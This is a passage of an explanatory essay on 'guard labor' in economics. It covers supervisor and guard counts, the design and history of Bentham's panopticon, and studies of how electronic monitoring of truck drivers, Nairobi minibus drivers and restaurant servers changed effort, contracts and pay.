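| Guards, police, military and prisoners | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Supervisors account for about three quarters of the increase since 1890. The bottom row, which is what most people would think of as "guard labor", was higher in 1966 than in 2002. The military share fell from a peak of 5.4 percent in 1966 to 1.5 percent in 2002, while the shares of guards and prisoners grew. The share of guards working for private employers rose from 28 percent in 1890 to 47 percent in 2002.

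More than half of the rise occurred between 1929 and 1948, when the share of supervisors jumped from 1.4 to 9.8 percent. Bowles and Jayadev also changed their source between those years. For the years before the Second World War, and again for 2002, they use the census category of managers and administrators. In between, they use an official dictionary of occupations and count the jobs that consist mainly of supervising people. They report that the two sources agree closely in years when both exist. Even so, the jump between 1929 and 1948 deserves less confidence than the slower rise afterward.

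The number of supervisors depends on the definition. In a 1980 survey, 19.7 percent of the American labor force said they directed the work of more than one subordinate, 15.4 percent said they could affect their subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal, and 10.6 percent met both criteria. The dictionary gives 11.7 percent for 1979, near the bottom of this range. But job titles are a poor guide to who supervises, since 15 percent of managers in the survey reported no supervisory authority and two fifths of craft workers reported some.

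The most recent count appears to be in Petach and Wilson's *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (2024). They define guard labor as occupations devoted to getting work out of others, and find that its share of the labor force rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017. These figures do not extend the older series. Petach and Wilson count people employed in certain occupations, which leaves out the unemployed, yet their 1950 figure is higher than Bowles and Jayadev's for 1948, so they must classify more jobs as guard labor.

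Petach and Wilson also compare local labor markets within the United States. Guard labor is more common where household incomes are more unequal, fewer workers belong to a union, and measures of racial animosity are higher. A rise in the share of supervisors lowers other workers' wages, which is consistent with the trade-off between pay and monitoring.

In a 2014 newspaper article, Bowles and Jayadev gave a much smaller count. They estimated that 5.2 million Americans worked in guard labor, served in the armed forces or made weapons in 2011, about 3 percent of the labor force. In an article on whether the number of guards reflects American inequality, the news site Quartz pointed out that their chart used a government category, protective services, which includes firefighters and animal-control officers. Private security guards made up only about a third of it. The category grew by 274,000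 jobs between 2003 and 2013, and just under 40 percent of those jobs were for security guards.

### Comparisons between countries

Bowles and Jayadev also estimate guard labor for a group of rich countries around 2002, leaving out police and private guards for lack of comparable figures. Their estimates range from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain, the United States and Greece.

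Countries with similar totals of guard labor can discipline workers in very different ways. The United States had less than half the unemployment of Spain or Greece but 50 percent more supervisors. Sweden had 40 percent fewer supervisors than Norway but 50 percent more unemployment. This is consistent with the model, in which workers who fear a long spell without a job need less supervision. But Bowles and Jayadev do not show that this is why countries with more unemployment have fewer supervisors.

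In Sweden, 4.4 percent of the labor force were supervisors, about a third of the American share. Even among craft workers, 39.2 percent had some authority over others in the United States, compared with 9.7 percent in Sweden. In later work, Bowles and Jayadev suggest that continental welfare states may need fewer people to maintain order because they have higher wages and larger social transfers.

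Guard labor rises with income inequality across eight countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden), with a correlation of 0.91. Its correlation with a measure of how far incomes fall into separate and distant clusters is 0.94. With so few countries, the true correlation with inequality could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. Bowles and Jayadev say that adding the other countries does not change the basic result. They attribute the association almost entirely to supervisors, whose share has a correlation of 0.71 with inequality, and they claim no causal effect.

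Inequality might make people trust each other less, so that employers watch workers more. Causation might also run the other way, since supervisors usually earn more than the people they supervise, and a country with more supervisors will tend to have a wider spread of incomes. Weak unions could cause both inequality and more supervision. Acemoglu and Newman's model gives a reason to expect this, because unions raise wages and higher wages make monitoring less necessary.

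Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, tested the link between inequality and guard labor in the 50 American states and the District of Columbia. They propose that enforcing drug laws leads people to settle disputes violently, which damages trust and prompts businesses to hire guards. A state that spent 1 percent more per person on drug enforcement had 0.42 to 0.49 percent more guards per inhabitant. Only one of six measures of inequality had a statistically significant association with the number of guards.

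That one measure, based on household incomes, had a larger effect than drug enforcement. A typical difference between states in household inequality went with about 20 percent more guards, while a typical difference in drug enforcement went with 13 to 15 percent more. Several of the results for drug enforcement are only marginally significant, and spending had no significant association with the number of supervisors per inhabitant. The study weakens the claim that inequality explains guard labor but does not establish drug enforcement as the explanation, because the evidence on both comes from a single comparison of 51 places.

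### What the count includes and leaves out

Supervisors make up most of the total, so the count depends on the assumption that they enforce and do not produce. The economist Arnold Kling, writing at Econlib (2007), objected that supervisors add value. He contrasted Bowles and Jayadev with the economic historian Douglass North, who also found a shrinking share of people in direct production but thought that supervisors and similar workers make production more efficient. Kling argued that if supervisors only took output away from workers, firms could profit by supervising less, and workers would do better to work for themselves.

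The argument about profit does not refute the models, because supervision raises effort in them, and a firm that cut it would have to pay more to keep people working. In the numerical example, going from ten workers per supervisor to fifteen costs the employer 0.33 per worker, so no firm would gain from the change. Only people who can afford the land or equipment can work for themselves, and Bowles and Jayadev think many lack it.

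But Kling is right that supervisors do useful work, and Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that foremen solve technical and coordination problems as well as monitor workers. They also find that richer countries have more supervisors relative to the unemployed. One explanation they offer is that more skilled work needs more training and problem solving on the job. If supervisors spent half their time on such work, the American figure for 2002 would fall from 26 percent to about 18. Nobody has measured how much of their time it actually takes, and the share may have changed over the century.

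The unemployed and prisoners do not enforce anything, so counting them as guard labor makes a country with high unemployment and few supervisors, such as Spain, look heavily guarded. Kling suspected that this was why Bowles and Jayadev chose Sweden rather than France for a favorable comparison. France does not appear in their chart of rich countries. Leaving out prisoners and the unemployed, roughly one American employee in five performed guard labor in 2002.

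Bowles and Jayadev's count of guard labor omits some enforcement. They had no data on people who make locks, security systems or guns for private use, and they leave out the workers who made the trip recorders that trucking companies use to check on drivers. The count also misses enforcement by neighbors, which they suggest may account for part of the difference in guard labor between Switzerland and the United States, where someone kept awake by a noisy party is more likely to call the police than the neighbor.

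The count also mixes coercion with ordinary employment, because it includes both prison guards, who use force, and office supervisors, who can at most have someone dismissed. Most of the growth since 1890 comes from supervisors, so a rising total is not evidence that more people work or obey under the threat of force. The total also doesn't show whether enforcement has become cheaper, just as an estate's spending on guards doesn't.

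### If machines replaced the guards

Counting people is a poor way to track enforcement once machines do part of it. Suppose a firm installs cameras and dismisses half its guards. If the dismissed guards find productive work, guard labor falls. If they remain unemployed, the total stays the same, because Bowles and Jayadev also count the unemployed as guard labor. The people who make and maintain the cameras count as productive workers. Guard labor would fall less if an army replaced soldiers with autonomous weapons, because the count includes workers who make military equipment. A police force that bought facial recognition might hire fewer officers or different ones, but the number of officers would not show how many people the force could watch in either case.

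Bowles and Jayadev also suggest subtracting the cost of maintaining a country's institutions when calculating its net income, as accountants already do with the wear and tear of buildings and equipment. This would account for machines better than counting guard labor does, because the cost could include cameras and software as well as wages. But it would still fall if the machines were cheap, however much monitoring they did.

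In the numerical example, suppose that a camera system lets each supervisor watch four times as many workers equally well and, for simplicity, that the system itself costs nothing. The employer's cheapest choice changes from one supervisor for every ten workers to one for every twenty. The chance of catching a slacker rises from 0.71 to 0.83, and the wage falls from 7 to 6. A census would record half as many supervisors, although workers are watched more closely. The employer's costs fall by 2 per worker, of which 1 is a real saving on supervision and 1 comes from the worker, who loses half her rent.

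## The panopticon as a prison that needs few guards

A building's design can also reduce the number of people needed to keep watch. The panopticon is a design for a circular prison or workshop in which one hidden person at the center can look into every room. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made it famous, but the idea came from his younger brother Samuel, a naval engineer.

In 1784 Samuel went to Krichev, in what is now Belarus, to manage factories and build ships on the estate of Prince Potemkin, a favorite of Catherine the Great. In 1786 he drew up a plan for a workshop with an inspector at its center. Historians have usually explained the plan as a way to oversee unskilled serfs, as Semple (1993) does in *Bentham's prison*. Werrett (1999), in *Potemkin and the Panopticon*, argues that Samuel's trouble came from some twenty skilled workers he had brought from England to train and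 supervise the serfs, and not from the serfs themselves. These workers were accused of laziness, theft, quarreling and drinking in a report from September 1786. Jeremy, who was visiting, wrote his letters about the design while the brothers were dealing with one of the worst of them. The timing supports Werrett, though Samuel's own notes are lost. Potemkin sold the estate in 1787, before the workshop was built.

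### How one hidden inspector covers many cells

Jeremy Bentham turned the workshop into a prison in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a set of letters dated 1787 and published in 1791. The cells line the edge of a circular building, with an inspector's lodge in the middle. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an iron grating on the inner side, so daylight shows the prisoner to anyone in the lodge. Lamps with reflectors do the same at night. Blinds cover the lodge windows, and partitions inside the lodge keep light from passing through and revealing the inspector. The walls between cells extend a few feet past the gratings so that prisoners cannot see one another. A building 100 feet across would hold 96 people on two floors, both visible from a single floor of the lodge, or 288 people on six floors.

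Bentham would have liked to watch every prisoner at every moment. Since that was impossible, the next best thing was to give each prisoner reason to think someone was watching and no way to check.

A small calculation shows how much this saves. Suppose the inspector looks into one cell at a time, chosen at random, for five seconds. He then takes 12 looks a minute. With N cells, the chance that at least one of n looks falls on a given prisoner is

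p = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

| Length of the offense | Chance of being seen, 96 cells | Chance of being seen, 288 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12% | 4% |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 34% |
| 1 hour | over 99% | 92% |

One inspector is therefore enough to stop slow offenses, such as cutting through a bar. Bentham makes the same point about escapes, which usually take hours of uninterrupted work. Quick offenses mostly go unseen. By the deterrence condition, the punishment for a one-minute offense in the smaller building would have to exceed about 8.5 times the gain, compared with 1.4 times for a ten-minute offense.

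These chances hold only if the inspector is hidden. If prisoners could see him, they would wait until he looked elsewhere, so visible guards would have to watch all the cells at once. If each guard could watch eight cells, 96 cells would need twelve guards. A hidden inspector can also leave the lodge. Suppose he is away half the time, in long stretches that nobody can predict. A ten-minute offense then carries a 36 percent chance of detection at any hour. If the prisoners could see into the lodge, the chance would be 72 percent while he was there and zero while he was away, so they would act while he was away.

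An inspector who looks into cells at random may leave some unchecked for a long time. One who went round 96 cells in a fixed order would finish in eight minutes and catch every offense that lasted longer, but a prisoner who worked out the order would have almost eight safe minutes after each look. Samuel later found a mechanical way to make inspection unpredictable, which Steadman (2012) describes in *Samuel Bentham's Panopticon*. At the naval School of Arts that Samuel built in St Petersburg in 1807, the inspector sat in a counterweighted chair and pulled himself up and down a shaft on ropes, so he could appear at any floor without warning. The building burned down in 1818.

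Jeremy Bentham did not think the lodge could stay empty for long. Prisoners would try small offenses, then larger ones if they got away with those, and would soon learn how strict the inspection was. He therefore wanted as much actual watching as possible for the least money. He thought the inspector's family should live in the lodge, because they would watch the cells if they had no other amusement. Only the inspector would be paid.

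Bentham also expected to save on thick walls and irons. But a prison with one watcher for 96 prisoners would still need other workers. He estimated that carrying water to two or three hundred cells could keep one man constantly busy, and he suggested pipes and taps partly to save that labor.

### A contractor who keeps the profit

Bentham wanted to give the prison to whichever contractor offered the best terms and let him keep what the prisoners' work earned. He hoped to be that contractor, and according to *Jeremy Bentham and the New South Wales convicts* (Jackson 1998), he hoped to make a fortune. The contractor would hold the post for life unless someone proved misconduct. He would have to provide only bread and water, and prisoners would work for anything better. Since they could not work for anyone else, he could pay them far less than free workers earned and then overcharge them for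 meat and beer.

The panopticon relied less on inspection to make prisoners work than its architecture suggests. In his letter on factories, Bentham says that watching workers is useful when they earn by the hour but adds little when they earn by the piece. His prisoners were to earn by what they produced, so hunger, boredom and pay would be their main reasons to work. The inspector's lodge was there mainly to prevent escapes and violence.

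A contractor who keeps the profit has an incentive to employ few guards, but also to neglect prisoners who earn him nothing. Bentham proposed to discourage this neglect by tying the contractor's pay to deaths. In his example, a prison holds 300 people, and one in twenty are expected to die in a year. The government gives the contractor £10 in advance for each of these 15 expected deaths, and he pays back £10 for every prisoner who dies or escapes. If no one escapes, he gains £50 if 10 prisoners die and loses £50 if 20 die.

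Bentham told the prime minister, William Pitt, in 1791 that between a fifth and a sixth of the men on the hulks, the old ships on which Britain held convicts, died each year, according to the editors' introduction to Bentham's *Panopticon versus New South Wales and other writings on Australia* (2022). At that rate, 50 to 60 of his 300 prisoners would die, and the contractor would lose £350 to £450. Still, the payment gives the contractor a reason to spend only up to £10 on saving a prisoner whose work is worth nothing to him, though Bentham was willing to double the payment.

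The contractor could watch his staff from the lodge as easily as he watched the prisoners. To keep the contractor in check, Bentham would have made him publish his accounts under oath and open the prison to the public. In an ordinary prison, a magistrate had to go from cell to cell, which gave the keeper time to tidy the worst cells and threaten the prisoners in them. A visitor to the lodge would see the whole prison at once. Curious strangers would inspect it without pay, though they could report only what they saw during their visits.

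Bentham had little idea what the panopticon would cost. He guessed, "to speak at random", that the government might pay £6,000 to £10,000 a year for 3,000 convicts, or about £2 to £3.30 each. He supposed shipping them to Australia would be more expensive, but admitted he did not know what the existing arrangements cost. By 1791 he was offering Pitt a prison at about half the yearly cost of the hulks. He made these estimates as a bidder, and no working panopticon existed to test them.

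### Why Britain turned it down

Parliament authorized the prison in 1794 and voted £36,000 for a site in 1799. A draft contract provided for 1,000 convicts. Bentham then proposed at least 2,000, and when the Treasury agreed to that number, he asked for more money and a larger site. In August 1800 the Treasury suggested shrinking or dropping the scheme. It cited his higher terms and improvements in local jails and in the convict colony of New South Wales.

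The Home Secretary, the Duke of Portland, had raised another objection in 1799. Counties paid for the prisoners in their own jails, whereas the national government would have to pay for those in the panopticon. The panopticon could therefore have cost the government more even if it needed fewer guards. Bentham suspected instead that Pitt had privately promised two landowners to keep the prison away from their estates.

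The government gave up the scheme in 1803, and a parliamentary committee rejected it again after 1811. Causer, Finn and Schofield recount in *Jeremy Bentham and Australia* that Millbank Penitentiary opened in 1817 on the land bought for the panopticon, but the committee had rejected Bentham's principles of management as well as his building. Prison reformers particularly disliked the contract. According to *Panopticism and Recidivism*, they wanted a government-appointed board of trustees and thought a jailer working for profit was too traditional.

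### What went wrong in the prisons built on the plan

Steadman counts barely a dozen true panopticons in the past two centuries. Illinois built one of them, Stateville, between 1916 and 1924. Each round cell block had only a single glass guard post in the middle. The plan called for eight blocks, but the state finished only four and soon demolished three of those as unusable. The Presidio Modelo in Cuba, built a few years later, also had round blocks with a tower in the center.

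At Stateville one guard could see every cell, but the prisoners could also see him. A former inmate, Paul Warren, recalled that prisoners "know all the time where the screw is". This is hard to avoid because a cell front that lets the guard see in also lets the prisoner see out. Bentham proposed curtaining the lodge and cutting tiny peepholes in the cloth, which would have left the people inside almost in the dark.

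Even a well-hidden guard reveals himself when he has to intervene. In Bentham's revised design of 1791, a guard who saw trouble would have had to leave his gallery, run to a staircase and cross a bridge in full view of the cells, so the culprit could stop before the guard arrived. If the culprit didn't stop, someone would have to use force. Bentham proposed gagging prisoners who kept shouting, for example, and a guard would have to leave the lodge to do that.

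A small staff can carry out its threats only if few prisoners defy it at once. If two guards need fifteen minutes to subdue one person, they can deal with four an hour, so a lone offender will certainly face them. If all 96 prisoners rebel together, each has about a 4 percent chance of facing them in the first hour. The prison therefore needed walls between the cells to manage with few guards, since people who cannot communicate can hardly plan a revolt. But by 1791 Bentham had given up solitary confinement and planned to put three or four prisoners in each cell. Prisoners could also signal across the round building through the barred fronts of their cells. And because they surrounded the guards, they could trap the entire staff by seizing the two entrances.

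Most prison builders chose a different plan, with straight wings running out from a central hub. Steadman puts the number of these radial prisons at about 300 by the middle of the twentieth century. At Pentonville in London (1840–42), the cells had solid doors with peepholes. A guard could walk up unseen and look in at any moment, while someone at the hub watched the guards. Prisoners were as uncertain about being watched as Bentham had wanted, but the design took more guard labor. If walking makes each look take fifteen seconds instead of five, three guards are needed to match the chances in the table.

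### Foucault and the historians

The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the panopticon its modern fame in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He treated it as a model of how power works in modern prisons, schools, hospitals and factories, where people who know they are visible begin to discipline themselves. Older monarchies had relied on public displays of force, such as executions, and Foucault considered the two kinds of power incompatible.

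If people disciplined themselves in this way, watching them would cost almost nothing once the building was up. Bentham is more cautious in his letters, where the prisoners keep testing the inspector. The inmates of Stateville also kept track of their guard, which people don't do once they police themselves.

Werrett objects to Foucault's history. The design came from an estate under an absolute monarchy, and the Russian government and private owners later copied the St Petersburg school. Werrett also suggests that Samuel planned the workshop partly as a display for Catherine's tour of the region and that he echoed the layout of an Orthodox church. The evidence for these suggestions is mostly timing and resemblance, so it is weaker than the evidence about the unruly English workers. Semple defends Jeremy Bentham's motives and points out that he also wanted the public to keep governments under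 constant inspection.

Weinreich (2021), in *Panopticon, Inc*, notes that Foucault never mentions the private contractor. Foucault's account explains why prisoners might obey an inspector they cannot see, but it leaves out the contractor's profit, which Bentham relied on to keep costs down and prisoners alive.

### When software does the looking

In Bentham's prison, every added cell lowers the chance that the inspector is looking at any particular prisoner. Cameras with image-analysis software avoid this limit because they can monitor every cell at once. Suppose the software detects 90 percent of one-minute offenses. That rate is the same for 96 cells or 9,600, while a single inspector's chance of seeing such an offense falls from 12 percent to about 0.1 percent. The cameras need not be hidden, since prisoners are always being watched and not just possibly being watched. Recordings also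 let someone find an offense days later.

People still have to check the alarms and respond to them. If the camera in each cell raises one false alarm a day, 96 cells produce one every fifteen minutes, which one person can handle. 9,600 cells would produce between six and seven a minute. Prisoners may also learn what the software misses, much as they learned where the guard was. And a camera cannot stop an attack if nobody can reach the cell in time.

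Cameras also weaken Bentham's check on the jailer. A visitor to the inspector's lodge would have seen what the inspector saw, but only a camera system's operators see its footage unless they or the law give others access.

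## What electronic monitoring has done to contracts, effort and pay

Bentham could only guess how people would behave under constant inspection. Economists have since measured some of the effects of electronic monitors that employers put in trucks, minibuses and restaurants. The workers in these studies could quit, so employers who watched them more closely still had to offer terms they would accept.

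### Trip recorders in American trucks

Until the late 1980s, an American trucking company knew when a truck left and arrived, but little about what happened in between. A truck lasts longer at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver who goes faster can take a longer break and still arrive on time. Companies could avoid this problem by hiring drivers who owned their trucks and so paid for the wear themselves.

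These owner-operators were also harder to manage because they could more easily refuse return loads, which dispatchers usually arrange while the truck is already on the road. An owner-operator who dislikes the load can drive away, whereas an employee who quits far from base has to find his own way home.

On-board computers made it less risky to use employee drivers. A trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, logged speed, braking, idling and stops, and the driver handed in the data at the end of the trip. More expensive systems also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher during the trip and let the dispatcher and driver exchange messages. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, explain that researchers should treat the two devices separately because live location data help a dispatcher find loads as well as check on the driver, so their effects mix monitoring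 with better coordination. A trip recorder's data arrive too late to help with dispatching, so its effects on contracts come mainly from monitoring.

The two devices had different effects. Many shippers, the firms with goods to move, run their own trucks, and their drivers often unload and sort goods as well as drive. A trip recorder shows how these drivers divide their time. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of trucks run by shippers rose from 50 to 54 percent in the parts of the industry that adopted many trip recorders. It fell from 33 to 32 percent where live systems were more common, and did not change where few trucks had either device.

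In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard study drivers who own their trucks, using census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent over those five years, and from 21.1 to 13.9 percent among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base. Hardly any trucks had on-board computers in 1987. By 1992, about 35 percent of trucks driven by company drivers on the longest routes had one, compared with 10 percent of those driven by their owners.

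Owner-operators' share fell most where computers spread fastest, especially on long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and then rest. Baker and Hubbard attribute 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points of the overall 4.5-point decline to the computers. For the higher estimate, they use the type of cargo to predict which trucks got computers, since firms hauling chemicals, for example, wanted records to show their insurers whatever contract the driver had. The result depends on the method, because a simpler calculation that includes every group of trucks finds no clear effect. Nearly half of those groups had no owner-operators in either year and so could not show a decline.

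The surveys didn't record driving speed, so the evidence that drivers slowed down is indirect and comes from fuel economy. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon if a company employee drove them, but only 0.13 more if the owner did. Owners already had reason to drive carefully, so their gain probably reflects better maintenance, which would leave 0.16 from better driving by employees. With fuel at $1 a gallon, that improvement saves about $620 a year on a truck driven 100,000 miles, more than the recorder cost. However, the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant, so the evidence that monitoring changed driving is weaker than the evidence that it changed who owned the trucks.

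Baker and Hubbard did not measure what drivers earned, but the shift in ownership matters for drivers' bargaining power even if pay stayed the same. Without restraining anyone, trip recorders made it cheaper for companies to give the work to drivers who could not refuse a load or leave with the truck.

### Minibuses in Nairobi

*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer 2024) reports an experiment in Kenya that provides the best evidence on what monitoring does to workers. Much of Nairobi travels by matatu, a privately owned minibus. The owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target, which was about $31 at the start of the study. The driver keeps whatever he collects above the target, and the owner pays for repairs. A driver who falls short is supposed to hand over everything he collected and may not get the job the next day, but in practice drivers understate their takings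 to keep something.

This contract encourages drivers to damage the vehicle. Suppose a bumpy shortcut brings in $3 more in fares and causes $5 of damage. The driver takes it, because he keeps the fares and the owner pays for the damage. If the owner could see the route, she could forbid the shortcut and lower the target by $4, which would leave each of them $1 better off. If she forbade the shortcut without lowering the target, she would gain $5 and the driver would lose $3. The total gain from monitoring is $2 either way, but the owner makes the first proposal for how to divide it.

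Kelley and her colleagues put trackers in 255 matatus, each belonging to someone who managed only one. They gave a random half of the owners six months' access to an app that showed the vehicle's location, distance, hours, speeding and sharp braking. All the drivers knew about the tracker, so the comparison measures the effect of giving owners the data. About 70 percent of the owners with access opened the app every week, and half used it daily.

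| | Change when the owner had the data |
|---|---|
| Daily target | down about 5% |
| Driver's hours | up about 1.5 hours a day, or 10% |
| Repair costs | down about $2 a day, or 45% |
| Owner's daily profit | up 12 to 14% by the fourth month |
| Driver's daily earnings | no clear change |

The fall in the target is the least certain of these results, and was not statistically significant in the 2021 working paper, *Monitoring in Target Contracts*. The extra hours lengthened a working day that was already about 14 hours long. The device cost $125 and paid for itself within three months, and there is some evidence that owners with the data were more likely to buy another vehicle.

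Repair costs fell because drivers kept closer to their licensed routes and off rough roads. Kelley's *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, summarizing earlier results, reports no change in speeding or sharp braking, although owners could see both. Owners had used the data to stop the behavior that cost them money. When the researchers paid some drivers $6 a day to drive safely, speeding alerts fell by 33 percent and sharp braking by 17 percent. *The effect of incentive structures on driver behaviour and urban road safety* (Adego, Demeke and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to improve safety in 50 minibuses fitted with trackers in Addis Ababa. Publishing drivers' safety scores helped modestly, and fines helped less.

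If the Nairobi drivers earned the same each day but worked 10 percent longer, their hourly pay fell by about 9 percent. Kelley's earlier summary instead reports that hourly pay held steady. It also reports that the amount of takings drivers hid fell by about $1 a day, or 16 percent.

The working paper estimates how much each side gained or lost, counting the burden of the work as well as the money and treating the driver and his fare collector as one person. Before monitoring, the driver's employment rent, the lump-sum value of the job over his next best option, was $442. Monitoring reduced it by $31, or 7 percent, and was worth $41 to the owner. The net gain of $10 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

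These figures depend on how much more burdensome the work became, which nobody observed. Kelley and her colleagues infer an increase of 22 percent from the change in the target. The driver would have gained if the increase was below 10 percent, and his loss would have exceeded the owner's gain if it was above 25 percent. A version of the estimate that also matches the changes in pay and profit has both sides gaining, but only if the work became 9 percent less burdensome, which the researchers think unlikely given the longer hours.

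Yet 98 percent of drivers preferred to drive with the tracker, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). The working paper reports 96 percent, from a text-message survey that 60 percent of drivers answered. By then the other owners had also received the data, so the survey cannot be used to compare monitored drivers with unmonitored ones. A quarter of respondents said that relations with the owner had improved, 3 percent said they had got worse, and nearly all the rest saw no change.

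Many drivers told the researchers that the owner now trusted them. An honest driver suspected of cheating benefits from a record that proves otherwise, and the $31 estimate leaves out this benefit. The drivers may therefore have lost part of their rent and still preferred to keep the tracker.

### Theft, goodwill and stress

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants, belonging to five firms, that adopted software for detecting theft by servers in sales records. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so they could compare changes in restaurants that had the software with changes in those that did not yet have it. Theft fell and productivity rose. Revenue increased by about 7 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

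Most of the improvement came from the same servers changing their behavior, and little came from firms replacing them. Servers also earned more in legitimate tips. One plausible reason is that someone who can no longer steal has more to gain from selling an extra dish or looking after a table. Servers who had never stolen were probably better off, while those who had stolen gained only if their extra tips exceeded what they used to take.

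Monitoring can also reduce effort. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people who dislike being controlled respond to monitoring by doing less. The damage tends to appear in complex work, where an employer can measure only part of what matters, and in work that requires new ideas. The paper also cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who screened some production lines in a Chinese phone factory from view. Output on those lines rose because workers no longer had to hide the shortcuts and improvements they had worked out themselves.

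The average effect of monitoring across studies is small. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and experimental subjects. Monitoring was weakly correlated with higher stress and lower job satisfaction (about 0.1 in each case) and had no detectable relationship with performance. Misconduct was slightly more common among monitored people, the opposite of what happened in the restaurants.

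Monitoring can have large effects in particular jobs even when its average effect is near zero. The Nairobi owners and the restaurants were trying to stop a specific, costly act that the device could detect. Many other employers monitor general signs of busyness, such as time at the keyboard, which workers can fake. Employers may also monitor more where they already suspect misconduct, which would lead studies that only compare workplaces to understate the effect of monitoring.

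### Bargaining power and the labor share

An employer can profit from monitoring even if it adds nothing to output, because it lets him pay workers a smaller rent. Guy and Skott (2005) argue in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* that this helps explain why the pay of low-wage workers in the United States and similar economies fell behind from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. They define power as a worker's ability to affect the employer's results through choices the employer cannot fully control. Their example is supermarket cashiers, who could undercharge their friends unnoticed until bar-code scanners made this much harder.

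As in Bowles and Jayadev's model, a worker tries harder when effort does more to protect her job. Closer monitoring strengthens that link, so she works harder for the same wage, and the employer has less need to pay well.

Guy and Skott show that better monitoring of low-paid workers can lower their relative pay while raising their effort and unemployment. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, better monitoring lets employers keep discipline with less unemployment. That model holds effort fixed, whereas in Guy and Skott's model effort can rise, so a firm may get the same amount of work from fewer people.

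The usual explanation for rising inequality is that new technology increased the demand for skill. This effect is hard to separate from a loss of workers' power, because most inventions change both. Guy and Skott point to truck drivers as an unusually clear case, since satellite tracking left the skill of driving unchanged but made it harder for drivers to use slack in their schedules. They also note that British workers' effort increased during the 1990s, which a greater demand for skill would not explain. This evidence fits their argument but doesn't establish it, because they do not measure monitoring and pay in the same jobs.

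Askenazy (2020), in *Worker Surveillance Capital, Labour Share and Productivity*, applies similar reasoning to the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. A firm in his model has a fixed amount of capital to divide between production and surveillance. The worker's effort is

E = γ(w/A) + A^ε × S,

where A is the level of technology, S the capital spent on surveillance, and γ and ε fixed numbers. Workers compare their pay with what technology makes possible, so as A rises a given wage gets less effort out of them. A given amount of surveillance gets more. Once A passes a threshold, the firm starts to move capital out of production and into surveillance. Profits then grow faster, the labor share falls and productivity growth slows.

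With the values Askenazy chose, the labor share falls from 60 to 54 percent in ten years and productivity growth halves to about 1.3 percent a year. The American labor share outside farming averaged 61.7 percent from 1992 to 2002 and 56.5 percent from 2010 to 2019, while productivity growth slowed from 2.6 to 1.5 percent a year. Surveillance could therefore have had effects of this size, but Askenazy has no measure of how much firms spent on it, and economists have offered many other explanations for both trends.

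In explaining the productivity slowdown, he also assumes that surveillance takes much capital away from production. It took very little in the cases above; the Nairobi tracker, for example, cost about 2 percent of the price of a minibus. Cheap monitoring could still reduce the labor share by lowering rents, but it would not slow productivity growth by using up capital.

Automation provides better evidence that technology has eroded rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that between 1980 and 2016 automation in the United States displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than those workers could have earned elsewhere. The lost rents account for a fifth of the relative decline in pay among the groups most exposed to automation. Employers have the strongest reason to automate jobs with high rents, even where a machine is no more efficient,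 because the rent is a cost to them but not to the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that targeting these jobs wasted 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. They do not study monitoring, but Acemoglu and Newman's model of supervision shows that employers have the same reason to monitor too much.

### When workers have a say

If monitoring mainly took rents from workers, we might expect their representatives to block it. Belloc and colleagues tested this with a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. In Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, employers need the approval of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce monitoring technology. In many other countries, representatives have a right to be informed and consulted.

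Workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. Workplace size could explain this, since large workplaces tend to have both. But workplaces just above the size at which the law provides for representation also used more monitoring than those just below it. In workplaces where many people had to solve unfamiliar problems, monitoring was also associated with more innovation in how the work was done, particularly if there were representatives.

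Belloc and colleagues suggest that representatives make monitoring more acceptable by limiting what the employer may do with the data. Workers then have less reason to resent monitoring, so the employer loses less goodwill by introducing it. This is plausible, but the survey recorded only whether a workplace used data analytics to monitor performance, not how closely it watched people or what it did with the results. The study also doesn't show that represented workers kept more of their rents. It does show that workplaces can adopt monitoring even when workers have a say.

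### Effort, rents and the terms of work

Monitoring can change effort, rents or contract terms without changing the other two. It clearly changed effort in Nairobi and the restaurants, and probably did in long-haul trucking. Only the Nairobi study estimates the rent, which fell by a modest 7 percent. Owners may have left drivers most of their rent because replacing a driver was expensive. The working paper estimates that firing one cost 51 days of lost profit.

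In both Nairobi and American trucking, monitoring moved decisions from the driver to the owner or company, though drivers could still leave. The contracts did not become clearly freer or harsher overall. Nairobi drivers had a slightly lower target to meet but lost some control over their routes and hours. Under the old contract, the owner could see only the money, so he had to let the driver decide how to earn it. American trucking companies came to rely more on employees, who have less right to turn down a load.

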